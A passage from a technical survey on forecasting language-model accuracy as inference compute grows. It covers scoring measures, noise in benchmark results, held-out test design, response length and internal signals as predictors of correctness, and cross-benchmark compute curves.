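Over the six budgets and all values of $k$ from 1 to 10, the corrected forecasts were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. Modelling when answers arrive improves the forecast, since a version with hazards that stayed constant as the response got longer was off by 6.4 points, even with its own beta-binomial correction.

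These errors compare averages over all the test questions and all ten models, so errors on individual questions and models can cancel. For single responses, CRATER's predictions were only modestly better than those of a simple version that gave every question the same constant hazards. The mean squared error, averaged over budgets and the two types of finish, was 0.091 for CRATER and 0.100 for the simple version. The averages also hid errors that varied with difficulty. In the two models that Jiang and colleagues examined by difficulty, correct answers to the easiest questions initially arrived earlier than predicted, and those to the hardest arrived later.

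Allowing the correction to vary by budget reduced the average error from 0.9 points to 0.2, but predicted accuracy then sometimes fell as the budget rose. That can't happen when the cap only cuts responses off, so Jiang and colleagues kept the simpler version.

CRATER was tested on only one benchmark, MATH, with a cap of 4,096 tokens and the models' thinking mode switched off. Average response lengths ranged from 532 to 1,229 tokens, and only 3.4% of responses hit the cap. A reasoning model like the one Zavidnyi and colleagues tested, which rarely finished within a similar cap, would provide little data for estimating either hazard. CRATER also models the hazards only up to the cap, so it does not predict accuracy at 8,000 tokens.

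## Scoring a prediction: correlation, error and calibration

Nguyen and colleagues' Hill curves almost perfectly matched the data used to fit them but sometimes missed held-out accuracies by several points, so fit and prediction need separate measures. A forecast can also score perfectly on one measure of prediction and badly on another.

### Seven measures

Suppose a forecast gives accuracies $f_1, \dots, f_n$ at $n$ budgets, and the measured accuracies turn out to be $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

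$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar y$ are averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches those limits only when the points $(f_i, y_i)$ lie exactly on a sloping straight line. The coefficient of determination is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-f_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

When a least-squares straight line is scored on the data it was fitted to, $R^2$ equals $r^2$. On held-out data, $R^2$ can be negative, which means that always predicting the average measurement would have given a smaller total squared error.

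| Measure | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$ | First formula above | Do forecasts and measurements lie on a straight line? |
| $R^2$ | Second formula above | How much better is the forecast than guessing the average? |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | Replace all values with their ranks, then calculate $r$ | Is the order right? |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | Subtract the pairs in the wrong order from those in the right order, and divide by the number of pairs | For how many pairs is the order right? |
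| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average the gaps, ignoring their signs | How many points off is the forecast? |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square the gaps, average them and take the square root | How many points off is it, if large misses count extra? |
| Interval coverage | Find the share of measurements inside the stated intervals | Is the stated uncertainty honest? |

If a forecast for five budgets swaps two neighbouring accuracies but gets the rest in order, $\rho$ is 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is not, so $\tau$ is 0.8.

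Researchers also calculate correlations between compute and accuracy, which can depend on whether compute is on a linear or logarithmic scale. Suppose accuracy is 40%, 46%, 52%, 58% and 64% at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Pearson's $r$ is exactly 1 against the logarithm of the token count but 0.93 against the token count itself. Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 in both cases because it uses only the order of the values, which taking logarithms doesn't change.

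Calibration is the match between stated and actual uncertainty. It is usually checked by coverage, the share of measurements that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. If forecasts are independent, correct 90% intervals contain six or fewer of ten measurements only about 1% of the time, but eight or fewer 26% of the time. So if only six fall inside, the intervals are probably too narrow, while eight is little evidence of a problem. Coverage also needs to be judged together with interval width, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result.

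### A perfect correlation with a 15-point error

Take measured accuracies of 40%, 48%, 54%, 59% and 63% at five budgets, and three forecasts of them.

| Forecast | $r$ | $\rho$ | $R^2$ | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points too high everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.40 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 points off, alternately too high and too low | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact, except 10 points too high at the largest budget | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

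The worst forecast has the highest correlation because adding a constant to every value doesn't change $r$. The other two have the same mean absolute error, but the third forecast is much less useful to someone who cares about large budgets. An average over budgets can hide this difference, so a report should also give the error at each budget.

The opposite can happen on a saturated benchmark, where a model already gets nearly everything right. Suppose the measured accuracies are 95%, 96%, 95%, 96% and 97%, and the forecasts are 96%, 95%, 96%, 97% and 96%. The forecasts are never more than one point off, yet $r$ is 0 and $R^2$ is −0.79. Measured accuracy varies by only two points, so one-point errors are large by comparison. Still, the small errors don't show that the forecasts are good, since always guessing 96% would do at least as well.

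### What binning does to a correlation

Researchers who study response length often sort responses into bins by length and plot each bin's average accuracy. Suppose five bins of equal size, from shortest to longest, have accuracies of 80%, 75%, 70%, 65% and 60%. These averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation between bin number and average accuracy is −1.00. The correlation between bin number and whether an individual response is correct is only about −0.15.

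The two correlations differ because averaging removes most of the variation between single responses. The variance of the five averages is 0.005, while the variance of single results, with 70% right overall, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The square root of 0.005/0.21 is 0.15. Both correlations are correct. Average accuracy falls steadily with length, but length accounts for only about 2% of the variation in whether a single response is right. The correlation across single responses is the one needed for using length to pick out wrong answers, but some published correlations between length and correctness are computed from averages.

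The sociologist William Robinson made this problem famous in 1950. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) recounts that, in the 1930 US census, he found a correlation between race and illiteracy of 0.946 across nine regions but only 0.203 across individuals. The correlation can even change sign. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) describes another of Robinson's comparisons, in which states with more immigrants tended to have higher literacy, even though immigrants were less literate on average.

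Five bins also give only five points. If there were no relation, five independent, normally distributed points would still produce an $r$ above 0.88 or below −0.88 about 5% of the time, so a weaker correlation is not significant at the usual 5% level. With ten points the threshold is 0.63. Putting more responses in each bin makes the averages more precise but doesn't change these thresholds.

### Other ways to get a misleading correlation

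Pass@k never falls as $k$ grows, and neither does the share of problems solved under a token cap if raising the cap just lets the same responses run longer. Such curves can correlate strongly with budget even when the gains follow no obvious pattern. If four successive doublings of the budget add 9, 2, 0 and 6 points, the correlation between the number of doublings and accuracy is still 0.93. A significance test against zero correlation is meaningless for these curves because their correlation can't be negative. The size of the gain at each doubling is more informative.

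Estimates at successive budgets often share samples, as Kazdan and colleagues noted for pass@k. Hariri and colleagues, for example, measured how accuracy changes between 1 and 80 answers per question by taking nested subsets of the same 80 answers. If those answers are unusually good, much of the curve shifts upward, and it looks smoother than a curve from separate runs would. A missing point in the middle is then too easy to predict, because the estimates on either side use many of the same answers. Drawing fresh answers for the held-out budget avoids this.

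Pooling questions of different difficulty can reverse the sign of a correlation. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes as a relationship that reverses when the population is split into groups. For example, long responses could be right more often than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but less often overall.

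| Questions | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
| All | 76 of 100 right (76%) | 43 of 100 right (43%) |

As in the earlier test of easy and hard questions, most long responses are to hard questions. A researcher can remove this effect by comparing responses to the same question and then averaging the results over questions. A compute curve avoids the effect if every budget uses the same questions.

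### How much of the curve is noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions. If a model answers $n$ questions once each and its accuracy is $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 8.9 points on 30 questions, 4.9 on 100 and 2.2 on 500. A score of 60% on the 30 problems of AIME therefore has an interval from about 42% to 78%, wider than most of the gains that people try to predict.

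The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so it understates the error when they come in groups. On the reading benchmark DROP, which has many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary calculation.

Answering each question several times helps, but only up to a point. With $K$ answers per question,

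$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's success rate on a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer to it. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller shows that the two terms are 1/12 and $1/(6K)$. On 30 questions, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one answer each, and no number of repeats can bring it below 5.3.

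Someone predicting the score on the same 30 questions at a larger budget can ignore the first term, because the questions won't change. The remaining noise is 7.5 points with one answer per question and 2.4 with ten. Someone predicting the score on new questions of the same kind needs both terms.

Miller's formula for paired differences gives the precision gained by comparing two budgets question by question. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at one budget and 70 at another. If the two sets of results were unrelated, the 10-point gain would have a margin of error of 13 points. But usually many of the same questions are hard for the model at both budgets, so the results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 9.3 points, just small enough to distinguish the gain from zero.

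In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this noise by running nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on sets of 30 and 40 questions. The 15-point figure can't be a standard deviation if the answers are independent, because the largest possible value for 30 questions is then 9.1 points. It may be the gap between the best and worst runs. The same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8% between five computer clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

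Pass@k can be even noisier than average accuracy. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on a 30-problem contest, with eight attempts per problem, and repeated the evaluation with three seeds. Across the seeds, average accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%, and pass@8 from 33.3% to 50.0%, a difference of five problems. Over four contests combined, average accuracy ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

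### Repeating a whole evaluation

Hariri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. Exact replay means regenerating the same responses and scores, which requires the same seeds, software and hardware. It can fail even if the model always picks the most likely token, because a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the trace then changes too. Distributional reproducibility means that an independent run gives a statistically compatible estimate. A forecaster needs this second kind, which fixing the seed does not establish.

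Accuracy was highly repeatable in a test that kept the questions the same. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b answered 186 competition problems 80 times each in a main run and again in each of three repeat runs. Its accuracy was 62.80% in the main run and between 63.08% and 63.47% in the repeats. The test covered only one model at one effort setting, but the variation is about what chance would produce with nearly 15,000 answers per run.

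Uncertainty from the choice of questions was much larger. On a different set of 120 problems, again with 80 answers each, the best of 20 model configurations scored 75.56%, with a 95% interval from 68.81% to 82.18%. With a single answer per problem, the margin of error would have been about 7.7 points, so the other 79 answers reduced it by only about one point.

Hariri and colleagues calculated this interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 120 problems from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the accuracy. They point out that the interval covers only the choice of problems, not the effects of new answers, new judgments by a scoring model, or numerical differences between machines. Covering those effects requires independent runs, or resampling those stages as well as the problems.

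The order of the 20 configurations was more stable than their scores. Rankings based on one answer per problem had an average Spearman correlation of 0.967 with the ranking based on all 80 answers. But the configurations' accuracies ranged from 18% to 76%, so most were easy to rank, and each smaller sample was part of the full one. Hariri and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a general guarantee.

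With the same set of answers, accuracy can also rise or fall with compute depending on how the final answer is chosen. For the top model, increasing the number of answers from 1 to 80 raised pass@k from 75.6% to 91.7% and voting accuracy to 78.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token lowered accuracy to 65.8%. A replication therefore has to repeat the selection step on the new answers.

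### A held-out test

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, offer a good design to copy, although they predict accuracy from training compute. They fitted curves to models trained with up to $6\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much, on twelve benchmarks. One curve was a power law with two parameters,

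$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests to allow for guessing, and $C$ is training compute. The other had six parameters and could change slope partway.

The more flexible curve fitted the smaller models better than the power law did, with an average $R^2$ of 0.993 against 0.986. On the larger models, its average error was half a point higher, so choosing by $R^2$ would have meant using the curve that predicted slightly worse. The power law's error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. Its advantage is not conclusive, since each curve did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

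In a separate test, Krajewski and colleagues predicted pass@k on a programming benchmark. They fitted a formula to the smaller training runs with $k$ up to 32 and tested it on the remaining data. The average error was 1.1 points on the fitted data and 2.8 on the rest. They acknowledge not providing calibrated prediction intervals.

A similar test works for inference-time compute. The tester should choose the formula, the unit of compute and any rules for excluding data before looking at the held-out results.

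1. Hold out the largest budgets. For example, fit the curve to budgets up to 8,000 tokens and predict accuracy at 16,000 and 32,000. Leaving out a middle budget only tests whether the curve can fill a gap.
2. Hold out whole tasks. If answers to the same question appear in both the fitting and test data, a method can do well just by estimating how hard that question is. To support a claim about new benchmarks, leave out an entire benchmark.
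3. Hold out whole models, along with close relatives such as other versions or effort settings of the same model.
4. Make the same predictions with simple baselines. One is the last measured value, and another is a straight line through the last two points on a logarithmic axis.
5. Report the error in percentage points, with an interval, separately for each kind of held-out data.

Comparing a forecast with a baseline can change how good the forecast looks. In the earlier invented example, where true accuracy followed a power law, the log-linear curve was 9.5 points off at 64,000 tokens and the exponential was 9.3 points off. Assuming no gain beyond 8,000 tokens, the largest measured budget, would have been 10.0 points off, so both curves were hardly better than that baseline.

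For the interval in step 5, the tester can use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. The tester has to refit the curve to every resampled set, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the curve's parameters. If the claim is about new models, the tester has to resample the models too, and with only three or four of them the interval will be rough at best.

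The held-out measurements are also noisy. If each comes from 100 new questions with one answer apiece, even a perfect forecast will have an RMSE of about 5 points. An observed RMSE of 6 then implies a forecasting error of about $\sqrt{6^2-5^2} = 3.3$ points, assuming the two sources of error are independent. Prediction intervals should account for both this noise and uncertainty in the curve. They can still be too narrow if the formula is wrong, because refitting the same formula doesn't test its shape. Checking how often the intervals contain the measured accuracy at the held-out largest budgets can reveal this problem if there are enough separate forecasts.

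## Response length and internal signals as predictors of a correct answer

A compute curve predicts average accuracy over many responses. Someone with a single response may instead want to know whether it is right, so they can accept it, try again or pass the question to a person. When the model and effort setting are fixed, the response's length is the easiest clue to check. People who run the model themselves can also examine its internal calculations. Both clues carry some information about correctness, but published correlations often make them look more informative than they are.

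### Longer responses are usually less accurate

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tested eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high effort. The others were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each variant answered every question 25 times on GPQA Diamond and three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). They gave no instruction about length in the prompt. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five bins by token count and correlated token count with average accuracy across the bins.

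The correlation averaged −0.594 and was negative in 29 of the 32 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Averaged over the four benchmarks, that model's correlation was 0.47 at low effort, −0.54 at medium and −0.91 at high. Perhaps some low-effort responses are too short to solve the problem, so longer ones have a better chance. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B showed no such trend, with averages between −0.63 and −0.78 at all three settings.

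Higher effort nevertheless made GPT-OSS-120B more accurate, so long responses most clearly predicted wrong answers at the setting where the model was most accurate. By contrast, Ballon and colleagues found that o3-mini's accuracy fell less with length at high effort than at medium.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues propose a different measure of effort, the deep-thinking ratio, which is based on how the model arrives at each token. A language model computes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction.

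1. Read a prediction off every layer. The model has a final step that turns its internal state into a probability for each possible next token. Applying that step to the state after layer $l$ gives an early prediction, $p_{t,l}$, for token $t$.
2. Measure how far each early prediction is from the final one, $p_{t,L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical:
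$$D_{t,l} = H\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_{t,L})+H(p_{t,l})}{2}.$$
Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.
3. Find the first layer at which the distance is 0.5 or less. The token settles there.
4. Count the tokens that settle in the last part of the stack, from 85% of its depth onwards, and divide by the length of the response. In a model with 36 layers, these are the tokens that settle at layer 31 or later.

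Suppose the final layer gives the token "13" a probability of 100%, while an earlier layer gives it 20% and another token 80%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.61 bits, so the token has not settled. If a later layer raises "13" to 40%, the distance falls to 0.40 bits and the token has settled. The token still counts as settled at the first layer where it gets this close, even if the prediction moves away in later layers and then returns.

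In a response from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while the results of calculations and the final answer settled late. Chen and colleagues interpret late settling as more thinking, an assumption they support mainly by showing that the ratio correlates with accuracy.

### How much the ratio adds

They compared the ratio with token count and four measures of the model's confidence in its own text, using five bins for each.

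| Measure of a response | What it captures | Average correlation | Negative, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Length | −0.594 | 29 |
| Reversed token count | Shortness | 0.594 | 3 |
| Log-probability | Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | 0.527 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | The same average, on another scale | 0.219 | 10 |
| Negative entropy | How concentrated the predictions are | 0.571 | 4 |
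| Self-certainty | How far the predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely | 0.605 | 3 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Share of tokens that settle late | 0.687 | 2 |

The deep-thinking ratio has the highest average only because of GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the one variant for which longer responses were usually more accurate. Over the other seven variants, reversed token count averages 0.747 and the deep-thinking ratio 0.677. Chen and colleagues reasonably object that reversing the count is an after-the-fact adjustment, but someone who has already checked that longer responses are less accurate on a particular model could use the reversed count without extra computation.

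The ratio's two negative correlations were both on AIME 2024, −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. Each correlation uses only five bins, so even the positive results are uncertain. Of the 32 correlations, 12 exceed 0.88, the level needed for significance at 5% if the bins are independent.

Log-probability and negative perplexity show how much a measure's scale can affect its correlation. Perplexity is $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability, so the two measures rank responses identically and should put the same ones in each bin. But their average correlations are 0.527 and 0.219, a gap nearly four times the deep-thinking ratio's lead over self-certainty. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlations are 0.616 and −0.677. Unless the calculations differed in some other way, these gaps come only from the spacing of the bins along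 the horizontal axis.

The correlation also depends on the distance measure. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025 went from 0.869 to −0.698. They tested other settling thresholds on only one model and one benchmark, where 0.25 gave a weaker trend than 0.5 or 0.75.

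Independent tests on other models would help show whether the correlation with accuracy holds. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses a settling layer, but to find the tokens that matter for an answer, so it is not a replication. It adds a second criterion because late settling alone picks out too many tokens.

### The same question or different questions

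Hard questions tend to get long responses and wrong answers, so how much of the correlation could come from difficulty depends on how the responses were binned. With 25 responses to each of AIME's 30 questions, each of the five bins holds 150 responses. If the bins pool all the questions, the longest bin could contain only responses to the six hardest ones. Ranking responses within each question would instead put five responses to every question in each bin, so all the bins would have the same mix of easy and hard questions.

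Chen and colleagues describe dividing the sampled responses into bins and mention no ranking within questions, so they appear to have pooled responses across questions. Differences in question difficulty may therefore explain much of the average of −0.594. The same applies to the deep-thinking ratio, if easy questions tend to produce higher ratios.

In another experiment, they did compare responses to the same question. They drew 48 responses per question, kept half of them according to some measure, and took a majority vote. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks.

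| Responses in the vote | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Longest half | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| Shortest half | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Half with highest self-certainty | 83.2% | 77.1% |
| Half with highest deep-thinking ratio | 85.7% | 79.9% |

The shortest half of responses was more accurate than the longest half for both models on all four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 10.6 points. Difficulty therefore can't fully explain the negative correlation between length and accuracy. But for GPT-OSS-120B the difference averaged 1.5 points, which is small given its correlation of −0.54 on pooled bins.

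Voting over the half of the responses with the highest deep-thinking ratio was slightly more accurate than voting over all 48, and used about half the compute. Chen and colleagues saved compute by estimating the ratio from each response's first 50 tokens and stopping the unpromising responses there. They did not compare this with voting over a random half, which would have used about the same compute and might have been nearly as accurate, since extra samples add little to a vote that already has many. The gains of 0.9 and 2.1 points over the full vote are also small compared with the noise. They report both 92.7% and 90.0% for what appears to be the same vote by GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025.

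On that benchmark, calculating the ratio from the first 50 tokens worked as well as using the whole response, with 94.7% accuracy against 94.0%. A model can do little reasoning in 50 tokens, so the ratio may partly reflect how a response begins rather than how much effort goes into solving the problem.

### Correlations for single responses

Correlations are much lower across single responses than across bin averages. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) introduced TokenProbe, the share of a response's tokens whose log-probability is above the average for that response. A few very unlikely tokens can pull the average well down, so the share is usually 70% to 85%. They calculated it for five reasoning models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems.

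TokenProbe's correlation with correctness ranged from 0.197 to 0.367, so it accounted for 4% to 13% of the variation in whether a response was right. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 61.5% in the lowest quarter of TokenProbe values to 78.3%, 87.0% and 92.9% in the next three. The correlation across those four averages is 0.98, but across single responses it was 0.307. The 0.307 may come from a different run, but the spread of the four averages also implies a correlation of about 0.30 across single responses.

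A weak correlation can still be useful. Rejecting the lowest quarter of responses would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the rest from 79.9% to 86.1%, but the rejected responses would probably have included many to the hardest problems.

Zeng and colleagues also compared responses to the same problem on MATH and OlympiadBench, controlling for length, average log-probability and repetition. Responses with a higher TokenProbe were still more likely to be right, so TokenProbe reflects more than the problem's difficulty. In their results, token count had a correlation of −0.59 to −0.74 with correctness, considerably stronger than TokenProbe's. Some of this correlation may come from long responses that hit a token limit before reaching an answer.

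Further training can reverse the relationship between a model's confidence and the correctness of its answers. Zeng and colleagues found this after training models on shortened reasoning traces. They point out that repetitive errors can be easy to predict. A model caught in a loop may assign high probability to every repetition of a mistake. Using confidence to identify wrong answers therefore requires checking the relationship again after the model changes.

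### Counting where two models disagree

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, use a second model to help predict whether a response is correct. Both models read the response, and the researchers compare the models' next-token predictions at each position. They call a token divergent if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions exceeds a threshold. A response with many divergent tokens is more likely to be wrong.

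For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97–99% with no divergent tokens to 24–29% with 11 or more, depending on the second model. The correlation across bin averages was −0.985. Longer responses give the two models more chances to disagree, so Li and colleagues also divided the count by length. The correlation was still −0.937, but accuracy in the tenth of responses with the highest rate of divergent tokens was 45–54%. Length seems to explain only part of the effect.

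AUROC for single responses is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. The divergent-token count reached 83.8% for the same model and benchmark, and averaged 75.3% over eight models and four benchmarks. The average log-probability of the tokens, which needs no second model, reached 73.8%. Combining the count with the average token probability raised the figure to 80.8%. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps reached 90.4%.

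Asking the model how confident it was also worked fairly well. In tests on four sets of competition problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 stated its confidence along with each answer. The stated confidence had an average AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 67.3% for the divergent-token count on the same responses. However, asking for confidence changed how the model answered, and its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 51.5%.

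Li and colleagues mainly aimed to improve calibration, and they report a large improvement. They convert the number of divergent tokens into a confidence score that falls linearly from 95% at zero to 5% at ten. Its average calibration error was 13.0 points, compared with 42.4 for average token probability. But they calculated these errors on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so the errors don't show how well either score would be calibrated in practice. For example, Gemma3-27B was right 89.2% of the time on MATH-500, and its average token probability was apparently about 94%. That would be roughly five points too high in ordinary use, but it counts as an error of 44.5 points in the balanced set, where only half the responses are right.

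### Why these signals do not predict the effect of more compute

A signal that separates right responses from wrong ones at a fixed effort setting may not predict the benefit of a higher setting. In Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a higher deep-thinking ratio usually went with higher accuracy within a setting. But raising the effort increased accuracy and lowered the ratio, so someone who chose the setting with the highest ratio would have picked the least accurate one.

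Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher effort the model spreads its work over more tokens, each of which needs less revision. Because the ratio is the number of late-settling tokens divided by response length, it can fall even while that number rises. In their example, a correct response to an AIME problem had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 700 late-settling tokens. A wrong response to the same problem had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 late-settling tokens. Chen and colleagues caution that the ratio may not be comparable across models or effort settings.

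TokenProbe has a similar limitation, since its average can stay almost the same when accuracy improves. When Zeng and colleagues raised the context limit of Qwen3.5-9B from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 46.5%, but average TokenProbe rose only from 0.780 to 0.782. They regard this stability as a strength because it suggests that TokenProbe reflects the model rather than its settings.

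### Reasoning past the point of highest accuracy

Comparing whole responses can't show whether the later part of a long response helped. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. Six open models wrote 16 reasoning traces for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers stopped each trace roughly every 256 tokens and had the model write 16 answers at each stopping point. They measured accuracy at that point as the share of those answers that were correct.

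On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its highest value, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 points below that peak. Benchmarks with a larger share of tokens after the peak did not consistently lose more accuracy. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while on GPQA Diamond the figures were 61.4% and 17.0 points. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged. Among those that changed it, falls became more common relative to gains as the traces went on.

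The average fall in accuracy after the peak and the share of tokens after the peak are probably both overstated. Accuracy at each point is measured from only 16 answers, so the highest measurement is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy were 60% at all of 20 points along a trace, the best of the 20 measurements would be around 80%, and accuracy would seem to fall by about 20 points although nothing had changed. This bias appears in a check by Guan and colleagues, where using only four of the 16 answers at each point raised the average fall from 9.03 points to 11.07 and the share of tokens after the peak from 64.3% to 74.7%. Using more than 16 answers would presumably lower both figures.

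Another quirk of the share of tokens after the peak appears when a trace never leads to a right answer. The trace's highest accuracy is then zero, which it first reaches before any reasoning, so all of its tokens count as coming after the peak even though its accuracy never fell.

Choosing one token cap per question and applying it to all 16 traces gives a less noisy estimate, because each accuracy is then based on 256 answers. With the best caps chosen in hindsight, average accuracy was about 76%, compared with 72.3% for full traces. Caps that allowed 35% of the full token budget were enough to match the full traces' accuracy. A user would have to predict these caps before seeing the results. Guan and colleagues tested a published method for setting caps, and it did worse than the hindsight choice.

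## How compute curves differ between benchmarks

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained far more from higher effort on MathArena Apex than on GPQA Diamond, so a curve fitted to one benchmark may be badly wrong for another. McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, running up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with the same simple methods and very large budgets.

### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

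| Benchmark | Tasks | Marking | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 command-line tasks | Software tests | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software problems | Software tests | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | Code that checks the answer | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 100 expert questions from many fields | A language model compares the answer with a reference | 5 million |
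| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | A language model applies doctors' criteria | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 hacking exercises | Finding a hidden "flag" | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack on a company network | Steps completed, out of 32 | 100 million |

The main experiment covered the first five benchmarks and six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The results for the two cybersecurity benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests, which included six other models. Each model attempted each task five times.

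To let a run use such a large budget, McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace the earlier part of its history with a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. In the main experiment, they ran everything twice, once telling the model after each submission whether it was right and once telling it only that its answer had been saved. A separate model ended a run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

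They then plotted a cumulative curve. Let $s_i$ be the best score that run $i$ ever achieves, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it has used when it first achieves that score. The curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of four runs first submits a right answer after 200,000 tokens, another does so after 3 million, and two never do. The curve is 25% from 200,000 tokens and 50% from 3 million.

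This curve can never fall, because a run counts as solved even if the model later replaces its right answer with a wrong one. Without feedback, the model may be unable to identify which of its answers was right, so the curve measures coverage (how often at least one submitted answer is right) rather than the accuracy of a final answer.

To judge whether a curve is still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

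$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

Here $y$ is performance in percentage points, so $g_{\text{cap}}$ is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call a curve flat if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two runs that first succeed in the second half of the budget are enough for a curve to count as rising. On FrontierMath, one such run is enough. They offer the threshold only as a descriptive convention, and some curves could easily change category if the experiment were repeated.

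### Gains beyond the usual budget

For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at the cap with performance at the budget typical of published evaluations. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget between the two.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
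| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
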